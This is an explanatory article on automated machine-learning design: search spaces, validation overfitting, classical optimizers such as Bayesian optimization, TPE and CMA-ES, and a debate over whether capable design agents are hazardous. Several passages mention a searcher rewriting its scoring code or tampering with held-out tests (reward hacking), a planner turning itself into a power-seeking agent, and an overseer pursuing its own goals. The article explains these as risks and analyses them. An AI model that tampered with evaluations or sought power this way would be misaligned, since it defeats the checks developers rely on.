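# Automated Machine-Learning Design Tools as General Optimizers in the Development Loop

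## What does an automated model designer do?

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is the use of programs to make the design decisions that a machine-learning engineer would otherwise make by hand. An engineer building a model to sort photographs or forecast demand has to decide how large the model should be, how its parts connect, how fast it should learn and when training should stop. Theory rarely answers these questions in advance, so the engineer tries a design, measures the result and tries another. An automated model designer takes over this trial and error.

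*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) traces the systematic sweep over a grid of settings to Ronald Fisher's work on experimental design in the 1930s. Searches over the structure of neural networks go back to the late 1980s, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023), but they drew wide attention only in 2017, when Zoph and Le trained one neural network to propose the structure of others.

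Much of this work is routine engineering, and it usually produces a narrow model, one built for a single bounded task such as classifying images or forecasting demand. A narrow model seems safe to build, but the safety of the program that designs it depends on how that program works and what it can access.

### Once round the loop

Suppose a developer wants a small image classifier that assigns a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture to one of ten classes, such as airplane, frog or truck. The standard dataset for this task is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 labelled pictures. In *NAS-Bench-201*, Dong and Yang (2020) built networks for this task by stacking identical modules called cells. They fixed everything except the operations inside the cell. A cell has four nodes joined by six connections, and each connection carries one of five operations: two sizes of convolution (a filter that slides across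 the image), an averaging step, a plain copy, or nothing. Five options at each of six connections make 5⁶, or 15,625, possible networks.

Those 15,625 networks are the search space, the set of designs a searcher can propose. A cell with a fifth node is outside it, no matter how good the cell is. White and colleagues describe a trade-off between a small space built from hand-picked parts, which is quick to search, and a large one built from primitive parts, which takes longer to search but leaves room for designs no person has thought of.

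The proposer is the part of the searcher that chooses the next design to try. The simplest proposer picks a cell at random. The evaluator is the code and data that train the proposed design and score it. Here it trains the network on some of the pictures, and the score is the share of other pictures that the network labels correctly. In the last step, the update, the searcher adds the design and its score to a record that Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021) call the archive in *Hyperparameter Optimization*. Most proposers use the archive to choose the next design. The cycle repeats until time or money runs out, and the developer then takes the best design in the archive.

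The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) uses other names for the same parts, dividing the field by search space, search strategy and performance estimation strategy. The proposer carries out the search strategy, and the evaluator estimates performance.

### A problem inside a problem

The classifier's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and its hyperparameters, the settings that someone has to choose before training begins. Bischl and colleagues describe hyperparameters as inputs to the training algorithm and weights as its output. Dong and Yang, for example, trained all their networks with an initial learning rate of 0.1, a momentum of 0.9 and batches of 256 pictures, for 200 passes through the data. The network's layout is also chosen before training, so the letter *a* can stand for the whole design.

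Training looks for the weights *w* that make the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are, as small as possible on the training data. Different designs end up with different weights, hence the notation *w\*(a)* for the weights that training finds for design *a*. The searcher wants the design whose trained weights do best on data that training did not touch. White and colleagues write the two levels like this:

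$$\min_{a \in A} \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Here *A* is the search space, and the two *L*s are the losses on validation data and training data. Mathematicians call a nested problem like this a bilevel program. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classifies both hyperparameter optimization and architecture search as bilevel programs.

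Franceschi and colleagues explain why collapsing the levels and minimizing over weights and settings together fails. Many settings exist to limit how closely the model fits its training data. Weight decay, for example, penalizes large weights so that the network cannot simply memorize its training pictures. The penalty can only add to the training loss, so a search that minimized training loss would always pick the smallest penalty available, regardless of the data, defeating the setting's purpose.

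Because of this nesting, each evaluation of the outer objective requires a whole training run. Franceschi and colleagues mention that ResNet-50, a common image network, takes more than two hours to train on CIFAR-10 on a rented cloud machine. There is also usually no formula relating a design to its score, so the searcher can only try a design and observe the score.

A black-box search, or blind search, proposes new designs using only past designs and their scores. Some classical methods use more information. For example, some compute how the validation loss changes as a setting changes, and White and colleagues note that most modern architecture searches use shortcuts such as sharing weights between similar networks. These methods exploit the mathematics of training, which contains no information about operating systems or people.

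### Why the data comes in three parts

Dong and Yang divided CIFAR-10 into 25,000 training, 25,000 validation and 10,000 test images. The search uses the training images to set each design's weights and the validation images to rank the designs. The test images are kept out of the search and used to judge the final design.

The third part is needed because the searcher chooses designs by their validation scores, even though no network trains on the validation pictures. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky designs. If a thousand designs all had a true accuracy of 90 percent and made independent mistakes, their scores on 25,000 pictures would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, and the highest score would be about 0.6 points too high. Real designs tend to fail on the same pictures, so the true inflation is probably smaller, but not zero. Dong and Yang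 found that validation and test accuracy agree closely across their whole search space but much less closely among the top designs, which are the ones a searcher has to choose between.

Tuning can produce a worse model as well as an overly optimistic score. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that in roughly 10 percent of cases, tuning on validation error selected a configuration that did worse on new data than the default or the first one tried. The effect was usually mild but occasionally severe.

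Validation accuracy is therefore a proxy metric, a measurable score that stands in for what the developer wants, which here is a classifier that works on pictures nobody has taken yet. The standard check on the gap between the two is held-out evaluation, which means scoring a design on data or tests that the searcher could not use during the search. A lucky design has a validation accuracy that is, by chance, higher than its accuracy on new pictures would be. Reward hacking means raising the proxy metric in ways that do not serve its purpose, as a searcher would if it rewrote the scoring code to return 100 percent for every design.

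### Why not try everything?

Trying every combination of even six ordinary settings is impractical. Suppose the developer of the classifier considers ten values each for the learning rate, momentum, weight decay, batch size, number of cells and network width. That makes a million designs. At five minutes per trial, testing them all would take about nine and a half years on one machine. Each additional setting with ten values would multiply the time by ten.

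Dong and Yang trained every network in their space so that other researchers could look up the results instead of repeating the training. *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020) gives a time of about 0.7 hours for one CIFAR-10 training run in that space on a graphics processor (GPU). At that rate, training all 15,625 networks once would take about 11,000 hours, or fifteen months, on one GPU. A laboratory with many GPUs could manage this, but the space is tiny by the standards of the field. White and colleagues put NASNet, a popular space for image networks, at 10³⁵ designs.

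Developers can manage with a limited search because they seldom need the best design. If one design in a hundred is good enough, the chance that *K* random trials all fail to find one is 0.99 to the power *K*, which falls below 5 percent at 299 trials. At five minutes each, those trials take about 25 hours. When good designs are rarer, random search needs more trials, and a proposer that learns from earlier scores or uses prior knowledge is very useful.

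### The model, the searcher and the loop

In discussions of automated design, "system" can mean the classifier, the program that designed it, or the whole operation around them. A statement about safety may be true of one but not another.

The finished classifier is the narrow model, which maps pixels to ten scores and can do nothing else. The searcher is the program that found it, and the two can have very different abilities. Franceschi and colleagues recount how an automatic tuner adjusted the settings of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and raised its win rate in self-play from 50 to 66.5 percent. The tuner took a list of settings and a win rate as input and could not play Go itself.

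The development loop, which is larger than either, is the repeated cycle of proposing a model design, training it, scoring it and choosing what to try next, together with the people, code and computers that carry it out. It includes disks, network connections, passwords and a budget, none of which the classifier will ever interact with.

A related distinction is between tool AI, which computes an answer for a person to use, and agent AI, which chooses and carries out actions toward a goal. The classifier is clearly a tool, but this would be less clear if it turned out to be a mesa-optimizer, a trained or evolved model that itself performs a search toward its own objective.

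### Four families of searcher

The running example already includes hyperparameter optimization and architecture search. Program search goes further and looks for the learning algorithm itself. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started from empty programs. Each had three parts, one to set up memory, one to predict and one to learn, and random changes filled them with basic mathematical operations. The evaluator still ran each program on training examples and then scored its predictions on validation examples.

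Research agents are the newest family. In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) gives a language model a small but working training setup and lets it experiment overnight. The agent edits one file, which contains the network and its training procedure. It then trains the network for five minutes, checks the score, and keeps or discards the change. It repeats this cycle about a hundred times a night. A second file, marked as not to be modified, contains the code that computes the score. The human contributes a third file, which contains instructions in ordinary prose.

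In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran classical search methods and language models on this same task but gave them different information. For the classical methods, they extracted 14 settings from the code and fixed a range for each. When a design crashed because it needed more memory than the GPU had, the classical method received a score of 100, where a working design scores about 1 and lower is better. It could learn to avoid that region of settings, but it had no information about memory. The language models received a prompt that named the goal, the type of network, the dataset and the GPU, and warned them about running out of memory.

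| Family | What it may change | What the proposer knows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter optimization | Values of listed settings, within fixed ranges | Past settings and their scores | The 14 settings that Ferreira and colleagues extracted |
| Architecture search | Operations and connections of a network, usually inside a fixed skeleton | Past networks and their scores; in some methods, shared weights or gradients | The 15,625 cells of Dong and Yang |
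| Program search | The instructions of the learning algorithm | Past programs and their scores | The evolved programs of Real and colleagues |
| Research agents | Any code in the files they can edit, and the choice of experiments | Past results, plus general knowledge of code, computers and people | The overnight agent of Karpathy |

The two middle columns can vary separately. For example, Ferreira and colleagues also had language models choose values for the 14 listed settings, so a well-informed proposer searched a very small space. This kind of proposer, today usually a large language model, is a world-modeling proposer, meaning that it uses general knowledge of code, computers and people to choose the next design. It becomes a design agent when the language model runs the design loop itself by reading files, editing code, launching experiments and deciding what to do next.

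What a design agent can do depends partly on its sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits the files, network and resources its code can reach. In a strict sandbox, the agent may be able to do little more than a random sampler. With a loose sandbox or none, it comes close to being an open-ended optimizer, meaning that nobody has listed its possible solutions and means in advance.

Any of the four families could in principle produce the classifier the developer asked for, a fixed function from small pictures to ten labels. Testing the classifier would not reveal whether a random sampler or a language model with a shell and an internet connection had designed it. This raises the question of whether a designer that is not harmless can produce a harmless classifier.

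## Why might building a narrow tool require a dangerous designer?

A harmless classifier could need a hazardous designer if finding good classifiers takes the same abilities that make a program hazardous. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists this among the objections to tool AI: developing a safe tool may first require another AI that is itself dangerous. The essay gives the objection a single line, but its other arguments, and an older exchange about tool AI, supply most of the missing steps. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

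1. Good narrow models come from searching over designs.
2. The best searchers choose their experiments adaptively and understand what they change.
3. A searcher of that kind is a capable, open-ended optimizer.
4. A capable, open-ended optimizer is hazardous wherever it runs.

If all four hold, a developer who wants the best possible classifier has to run a hazardous designer in the development loop, even though the classifier can only label pictures. The danger is what the designer might do during the search. A classifier that turned out to be a mesa-optimizer would be a separate problem.

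The argument has a gap between its first two premises, because one is about good models and the other is about the best searchers. A developer who is content with a good model may not need the best searcher. If good designs are common enough, random sampling will find one without any understanding. The argument works only if good designs are so rare that only a knowledgeable searcher finds them, or if competition pushes developers to use the best searcher available.

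### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the distinction between tools and agents into this debate. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticized the institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI, for neglecting this distinction. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore.

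According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the data. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, while the agent executes the action. Programmers can choose the tool version whenever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which Karnofsky thought was possible for nearly all modern software. He expected that even an AI with general, human-level abilities could work as a tool.

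Under this definition, a program that tunes a learning rate is technically an agent, because it calculates which value to try next and then tries it, hundreds of times, without asking anyone. But it can only train a network with one of the listed settings, so any serious hazard has to come from a wider range of actions or from something in the calculation itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, focused on how the tool would calculate its answer. Karnofsky had sketched it as a short program that goes through all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the one with the highest score. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, pointed out that Google Maps does not check all possible routes. A route planner would more likely use a shortcut such as weighted A\* search, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to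 look and accepts a route whose length is within a known factor of the shortest. On harder problems an exhaustive check is infeasible, as it was for the developer with a million combinations of settings. The quality of the answer then depends on how the program decides what to examine, which Karnofsky's sketch left out.

Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but there is no quick way to find the smallest number of moves between two positions. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. The people who did this studied the structure of the puzzle, invented algorithms and ran them on a computer cluster. To outdo them, a planning system would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

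The cube-solving program fits the argument well because it is a narrow tool whose makers had very general abilities. But Yudkowsky asked for a solution better than any that humanity had yet found, and many useful models can fall well short of that standard. A search program can find a good cell among the 15,625 networks of Dong and Yang without any information about what a convolution is. How closely model design resembles the cube problem probably varies from task to task.

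Yudkowsky also doubted that a person could check what the tool reports. If a planner outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. A trained network is similarly hard to interpret, but the developer of an image classifier can check it more easily by running it on held-out pictures and counting the mistakes. This works without any explanation from the designer, as long as the designer has not tampered with the test.

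*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same theme, describes a hypothetical planner that has to find the best plan using everything its controller owns. The planner itself is one of the controller's most useful possessions, so for almost any goal the best plan may be to turn the planner into an agent with that goal. A commenter objected that Google Maps, when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give the route to Timbuktu.

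The two sides have different search spaces in mind. None of the 15,625 cells is a plan for giving the searcher more power, so no amount of optimizing over them can produce one. A planner that writes free text or code can express such a plan. The premise about open-ended optimizers therefore depends on the size and content of the search space, and a strong searcher with a short list of options does not satisfy it.

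### Does acting make a system smarter?

Gwern gives a reason to think the best searchers will be agents. The familiar economic argument for agents is that they get more done. Gwern adds that they also learn better, because learning involves many choices that a system can make well or badly. While computing an answer, a network can choose which parts of a picture to concentrate on and how long to keep going. During training, something has to pick the next examples and the size of each adjustment. Before training, something has to set the hyperparameters and the network's layout. Gwern sees no principled difference between setting a learning rate and choosing the number of layers, and treats both as actions.

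A learner that chooses its own examples, an approach called active learning, can need far fewer labels. Suppose it has to find the cutoff on a line between points labelled "no" and points labelled "yes". With randomly chosen points, it needs on the order of a thousand labels to locate the cutoff to within a thousandth of the line's length. If it can repeatedly ask for the label of the midpoint and discard the wrong half, it needs about ten, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For a tolerated error ε, the number of labels drops from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), a saving that Gwern cites from the active-learning literature.

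But this learner's only action is to choose a point on a line. Many of Gwern's examples are similarly limited, such as clinical trials that stop early once the answer is clear, or experiments that shift samples to whichever option is hardest to estimate. These examples are good evidence that adaptive search beats a fixed plan, but much weaker evidence that a searcher has to understand the wider world, and they do not show that it needs an open-ended set of actions.

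Gwern's most relevant case is a hypothetical design service. A customer uploads a dataset and a price for each kind of error. A large neural network on a GPU cluster then searches over architectures and hyperparameters, weighing computing costs against errors and applying what it learned from thousands of earlier customers. The customer sees only the resulting model. This designer would be adaptive and have extensive knowledge of models, but nothing in the description requires it to know about people or operating systems.

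### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can decline to do anything except answer questions, so whatever a tool can do is among the things an agent can do. Let *T* be the set of policies open to a tool, *A* the set open to an agent, and *V*(π) the performance of a policy π. Then:

$$T \subseteq A \quad \Rightarrow \quad \max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi)$$

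The inequality is correct, since adding options to a set cannot make its best member worse. But it compares the best policy in each set, and a real system's training may not find that policy. Gwern therefore adds the conditions that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where action does not help and, where action does help, a long enough horizon for the gains to outweigh the losses from exploring.

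The horizon condition matters for a small search. A developer who needs one of the good designs that make up 1 percent of the space has a 4.9 percent chance of missing all of them in 300 random trials. Suppose an agent that also has 300 trials spends the first 30 testing whether a different way of sampling the training data helps. If it doesn't help, the agent has 270 trials left and its chance of failure is 6.6 percent. If it doubles the share of good designs, the chance of failure falls to 0.4 percent. With only 30 trials in total, the experiment would use up the whole search, and with 30,000, losing 30 would hardly matter.

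Ordinary tuning already shows how the data condition can fail. Because of overtuning, described earlier, a tuner sometimes returns a worse configuration than the one it started from. By the superset argument this should never happen, since the tuner can always return the starting configuration, but noisy scores can make a worse one look better.

The proof is also limited to performance. The larger set *A* contains every harmful policy as well as the idle ones, and an agent that can stay idle may still act. The superset argument therefore supports, at most, the premise about the best searchers, and mainly for developers with large budgets. It gives no reason to think such searchers are either hazardous or safe.

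### Drexler's bounded designer

The most developed opposing case is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a bounded task with bounded resources, and designing new systems is one of those tasks.

Drexler argues that optimizing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. The designer receives a specification, some machines and a deadline, and the job doesn't require open-ended activity in the world. The developer's search for a classifier is an example, since it has a fixed list of settings and ends when the budget runs out. Drexler applies the same reasoning to the design of the system that designs classifiers, and again to the level above that.

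Drexler also disputes the common assumption that stronger optimization means more danger. He thinks it holds for open-ended goals with weak limits on resources. For a bounded goal with costs attached, he expects the opposite, because abilities that do not serve the task waste resources. A race car cannot carry a load of passengers, and an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle. Drexler makes the point in words, but a simple formula captures it:

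$$J(s) = \text{performance}(s) - \lambda \cdot \text{resources}(s) - \mu \cdot \text{side effects}(s)$$

Here *s* is the system under design, *J* is the score the designer maximizes, and λ and μ are penalty weights. When λ is high, a translation system that includes a route planner scores worse than one without it. The developer can even set λ above the real cost of computing to keep the system lean. Under this kind of pressure, components of a development system will have, in Drexler's phrase, "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

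Drexler also claims that automated research does not need a single agent in charge. Developers today assemble existing components and training methods, train the result on task data, and revise it. Programs can take over these steps one by one while people move toward describing tasks and judging results. AI technology could then speed up its own improvement without any one program improving itself, much as loosely connected research groups advance the field now. If a technology were good enough to build a self-improving agent, Drexler argues, developers could use it sooner and more openly to speed up ordinary development.

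Drexler does not claim that any of this is guaranteed. Well-behaved components can behave unexpectedly when combined, and he devotes a section of his report to the risks of AI services. He also considers the possibility that people will reach general intelligence by building opaque, problematic agents. In that case, he suggests, people could use those agents' abilities to build compact systems that lack the information and goals of a dangerous agent, which comes close to accepting a hazardous designer in order to get a safe product.

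### What the prices leave out

Drexler argues that optimization tends to reduce risk, but explicitly on the condition that objectives have limits in space, time and scope, and that the score penalizes resource use and unintended effects that matter to people. If μ is zero, the score doesn't penalize a designer for filling a shared disk or taking another team's GPU time.

Drexler's condition is easiest to meet in the searches that were least worrying to begin with. Karpathy's overnight agent meets only part of it, because its training runs have a time limit but its score does not count side effects. Ignoring side effects is harmless in a search over the 15,625 cells, since choosing a cell has hardly any. For an agent that edits code and runs commands, a developer would have to penalize side effects that nobody has listed.

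A penalty on computation keeps the classifier small, but it doesn't affect the designer unless someone optimizes the designer under the same penalty. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, argues that he neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. His report had left the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. With foundation models, the more general system can be the cheaper one. A developer who wants a proposer that can work with code will usually find it cheaper to rent a general language model than to train one specialized in image classifiers, and the rented model will contain a great deal of knowledge unrelated to the task.

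In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) objects to the plan of building general ability out of bounded parts. He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He says many complex tasks can't be split into separate pieces. To write his post, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. Ngo expects that if people specify each part and how the parts connect, their systems will lose to ones that learn their own internal organization.

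Even where good bounded services exist, something has to combine them for new tasks. Ngo calls this an overseer and thinks it would need to understand the world broadly and operate for long periods to carry out and monitor plans. If the overseer pursued goals of its own, it would use the bounded services to do so.

Model design fits Drexler's picture better than Ngo's example of essay-writing does. The work splits into a proposer and an evaluator, and only designs and scores need to pass between them. The work around the search is harder to split. It includes deciding which data to collect, which settings to search over and when to abandon an approach. People have traditionally done this work, and a design agent that takes over part of it acts as Ngo's overseer. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case they disagree about how well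 such an assembly would compete. Ngo accepted that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman system arrived, and he rated systems of services as much less likely than unified agents to cause an existential catastrophe.

### Prediction does most of the work

In his 2019 Slate Star Codex review of Drexler's report, Scott Alexander asked how far agency can be separated from thinking. Animals choose where to direct their attention, and people choose which books to read and which part of a problem to tackle first. He noted that AI systems had so far solved very hard problems without making such choices in an agent-like way, and wondered whether that could continue.

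In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) finds a partial answer in large language models. He compares them to a forklift, which lets an ordinary person lift more than a champion weightlifter. A model trained to continue text adds intelligence without adding aims, much as a forklift adds strength. Barak estimates that in a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, the text predictor would account for 99.9 percent of the computing, and the layers that make it an agent would account for the rest. He reasons that nobody can make trillions of adjustments to a model if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. The percentage was a rough figure for the models of 2023, and it would be lower for a developer who does more training by trial and error.

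This seems to conflict with Gwern, who argues that a system limited to static data cannot bootstrap itself. In Gwern's example, a dataset of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system could not learn to grip from it. Text is different because people wrote it after trying things, and they often recorded what worked. Gwern makes a similar observation about Go, where training on human games works far better than training on random boards because human players had already found the good positions. A model that has read decades of machine-learning papers and code benefits from experiments that other people ran. It can therefore rely mostly on prediction, partly because agents produced its data.

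A dangerous designer is still possible under Barak's view. He accepts that people can turn a predictor into an agent through further training or just a prompt, and that such agents may be a legitimate worry. If the agent layers need only a thousandth of the computing, then anyone with access to a strong predictor can build a design agent with little extra computing. One commenter on the post objected that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition encourages people to do so.

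However, his separation of intelligence from agency suggests another way to build the designer. A developer can have a language model propose designs to a fixed evaluator without letting it run commands or edit files. Ferreira and colleagues did something like this when they had language models choose values for 14 listed settings. The proposer understands what it is changing, but the search space stays closed, which contradicts the premise that an adaptive searcher with understanding must be an open-ended optimizer. The argument could still hold only if closing the search space reduces performance so much that developers are unwilling to do it.

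### Which premises can evidence test?

The premise that good narrow models come from search is the easiest to test. Researchers can use held-out data to compare the designs a search finds with designs made by hand. They also need to compare the search's designs with random picks from the same search space, because if experts have filled that space with good parts, almost any pick will do well, and the experts deserve more credit than the search.

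Researchers can also test whether the best searchers are adaptive and knowledgeable by changing the proposer while keeping the task, search space and budget the same. Comparing random sampling with a method that learns from past scores tests the value of adapting, and comparing that kind of method with a language model tests the value of understanding. The results hold only for the models and budgets tested, so they can go out of date quickly.

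Developers have some control over whether a searcher is open-ended. Anyone inspecting the setup can see which files it can edit, which commands it can run and which networks it can reach. An experiment can measure how much performance is lost by restricting this access. If the loss is small, a developer can get most of the benefit of a knowledgeable designer without using an open-ended one.

The premise that a capable, open-ended optimizer is hazardous wherever it runs is much harder to test, because it covers every setting and every level of ability. A recorded incident shows that one optimizer caused trouble in one setting. A long, uneventful run inside a sandbox is some evidence against "wherever", at least for that optimizer. Neither is a reliable guide to far more capable optimizers, and the disagreement about those rests mostly on theory. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay argues that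 a flawed design for an advanced AI fails in much the same way whether people call it a tool or an agent, but does not completely deny that tools may be safer. Drexler expects developers to learn from earlier, weaker systems which kinds are reliable and which produce surprises.

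## How do classical searchers choose the next design?

Classical searchers choose the next design by applying a fixed rule to the scores of earlier ones. What such a searcher can do is limited by the information its proposer stores. One example is the 14-setting version of Karpathy's overnight task that Ferreira and colleagues gave to classical methods. The score is a loss, the average number of bits a small language model uses to encode each byte of unseen text. Karpathy's agent had reached about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials.

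Random search draws a value for each setting from its allowed range and ignores all previous results. The proposer stores only the ranges and the state of a random-number generator, so it cannot learn to avoid crashes. In the runs by Ferreira and colleagues, 56 percent of random search's trials ran out of GPU memory.

### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to choose the next trial. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, traces the idea to work by Kushner in 1964 and Močkus in the 1970s. Frazier considers the method best suited to problems with fewer than about 20 settings and a budget of a few hundred trials.

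The usual model is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown scores of all designs as jointly normal random variables. A function called the kernel sets the correlation between the scores of any two designs, which is high when their settings are similar. After each trial, conditioning on the observed score updates the predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ for every untried design.

With a single past trial, the update is short enough to do by hand. Suppose every design starts with an expected loss *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the first trial returns a loss *y*. For an untried design whose loss has correlation ρ with that of the first one:

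$$\mu = m + \rho\,(y - m), \qquad \sigma = s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

If *m* is 0.985, *s* is 0.005 and *y* is 0.978, a close neighbour with ρ = 0.9 has a mean of 0.9787 and a standard deviation of about 0.0022 after the trial. A distant design with ρ = 0.1 has a mean of 0.9843 and a standard deviation of almost 0.005, so the trial has hardly changed its prediction. With many trials the calculation requires matrix algebra, but it still takes little compute compared with a training run.

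The searcher then needs a rule that turns μ and σ into a choice. The most common one is expected improvement, which Frazier derives from a thought experiment. One trial is left, and afterwards the searcher has to return the best design it has tried. If the new loss is below the best so far, *f\**, the gain is the difference, and otherwise the gain is zero. Averaging the gain over the model's predictions gives a formula that Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, use for a loss to be minimized:

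$$\mathrm{EI} = (f^* - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{f^* - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*.

Suppose the best loss so far is 0.978, and the searcher compares a risky candidate with a safe one:

| | Risky candidate | Safe candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss μ | 0.980 | 0.9775 |
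| Uncertainty σ | 0.004 | 0.0005 |
| *z* | −0.5 | 1 |
| Chance of beating 0.978 | 31% | 84% |
| Expected improvement | 0.00079 | 0.00054 |

The searcher trains the risky candidate, even though the model predicts that it will be worse than the best design so far. Because that prediction is very uncertain, the candidate could still turn out much better, and a bad result uses up a trial but carries no other penalty in the formula.

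The searcher's apparent curiosity in passing up a likely small gain to try something unfamiliar comes entirely from σ, which is large where there are few earlier trials nearby. If σ for the risky candidate fell below about 0.0033, the formula would choose the safe one. The searcher has only a curve of predicted losses with an error band around it. It has no information about what the settings control, or even that they belong to a language model.

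The proposer stores the ranges, the past settings with their losses, and the kernel's parameters. Snoek and colleagues count one length scale for each setting, plus the amplitude, the noise and the overall mean. With 14 numerical settings and 300 trials, the archive of past trials holds 4,500 numbers and the model has 17 parameters.

The developer has to add anything else they care about by hand. Plain expected improvement, for instance, ignores how long a trial takes. To save time, Snoek and colleagues fitted a second Gaussian process to the durations of past trials and made the searcher maximize expected improvement per second.

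The standard rule also maximizes expected progress in the next trial without accounting for later ones, so Snoek and colleagues call it greedy. Frazier notes that it is optimal when one trial remains but not necessarily when there are more. A rule that is optimal over many trials exists in principle but is extremely hard to compute, and in 2018 Frazier judged that approximations to it were not yet ready for broad practical use.

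### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

The tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE, works in the opposite direction. A Gaussian process predicts scores from settings, while TPE estimates which settings are common among good designs and rare among bad ones. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, sets out the steps:

1. Train some randomly chosen designs.
2. Split the archive into a small better group and a larger worse group.
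3. Estimate how densely each group covers the search space.
4. Draw candidates from the better group's density, and train the candidate with the highest ratio of better density to worse density.
5. Add the result to the archive and return to step 2.

Suppose the archive holds 100 trials and the better group is the top 15. If 6 of those 15 used a learning rate near 0.04, and so did 17 of the other 85, the shares are 40 and 20 percent and the ratio is 2. If the shares were reversed, the ratio would be 0.5. TPE compares the two groups in the same way, but it places a smooth bump around each past value instead of counting trials.

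Watanabe found that TPE explores more when its better group is smaller. The original version put a fixed 15 percent of designs in that group. A later version used a share that shrinks as the archive grows, so the group holds three designs after 100 trials.

TPE's inventors presented it as maximizing expected improvement, but Watanabe explains that their formulation ranks candidates by the probability of improvement. With a threshold of 0.978, that rule would choose the safe candidate in the table, which has an 84 percent chance of improvement, compared with 31 percent for the other. TPE therefore tends to search close to designs that have already done well.

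Its proposer stores the ranges, the archive, and the widths and weights of the bumps, and it recalculates the widths and weights every round. It can also handle settings that apply only to some designs. For example, a two-layer network needs no setting for a third layer.

### CMA-ES

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, can discard individual designs and keep only a description of where to look next. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, writes its sampling rule as:

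$$x_k \sim m + \sigma\,\mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

In this formula, *m* is the centre of a cloud of designs, and σ is now the step size, which sets the cloud's overall width. The covariance matrix *C* sets the cloud's shape and tilt. The searcher draws a batch of designs from the cloud, trains them and ranks them by score. It then moves the centre to a weighted average of the best ones, typically the top half.

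It also adjusts *C* so that steps in successful directions become more likely. If good designs tend to combine a higher learning rate with a larger batch, the cloud stretches along that diagonal. The searcher sets its step size using the evolution path, a running record of the centre's recent moves. It lengthens its steps when those moves point in similar directions and shortens them when the moves cancel out.

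The proposer stores the mean, the step size, the covariance matrix and two evolution paths, one for the shape of the cloud and one for its width. In the overnight task, 13 of the 14 settings are numerical. For these, the proposer stores 131 numbers: 13 for the mean, 1 for the step size, 91 for the distinct entries of the covariance matrix and 26 for the two paths.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores. Giving a crashed design a penalty score of 100 has the same effect as giving it a 2, provided every working design scores below 2. Hansen considers this kind of invariance important because results on one problem then carry over to a whole class of problems.

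### What does learning from scores gain?

Ferreira and colleagues gave each method 24 hours of GPU time and repeated each run three times. The runs started from a design that scored about 0.991. One of the methods was SMAC, a Bayesian optimizer that uses many decision trees instead of a Gaussian process.

| Method | Average best loss | Average trials per run | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
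| Random search | 0.9873 | 568 | 56% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 336 | 16% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 431 | 36% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 317 | 11% |

TPE improved on the starting design nearly four times as much as random search did. The three adaptive methods are too close to rank, since their scores varied more from run to run than from method to method.

TPE did better than random search mainly because its working trials were in better parts of the search space. Losing trials to crashes explains little of random search's poor result, although Ferreira and colleagues stress the importance of avoiding crashes. Most crashed trials ended within 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 working trials per run, compared with about 280 for TPE.

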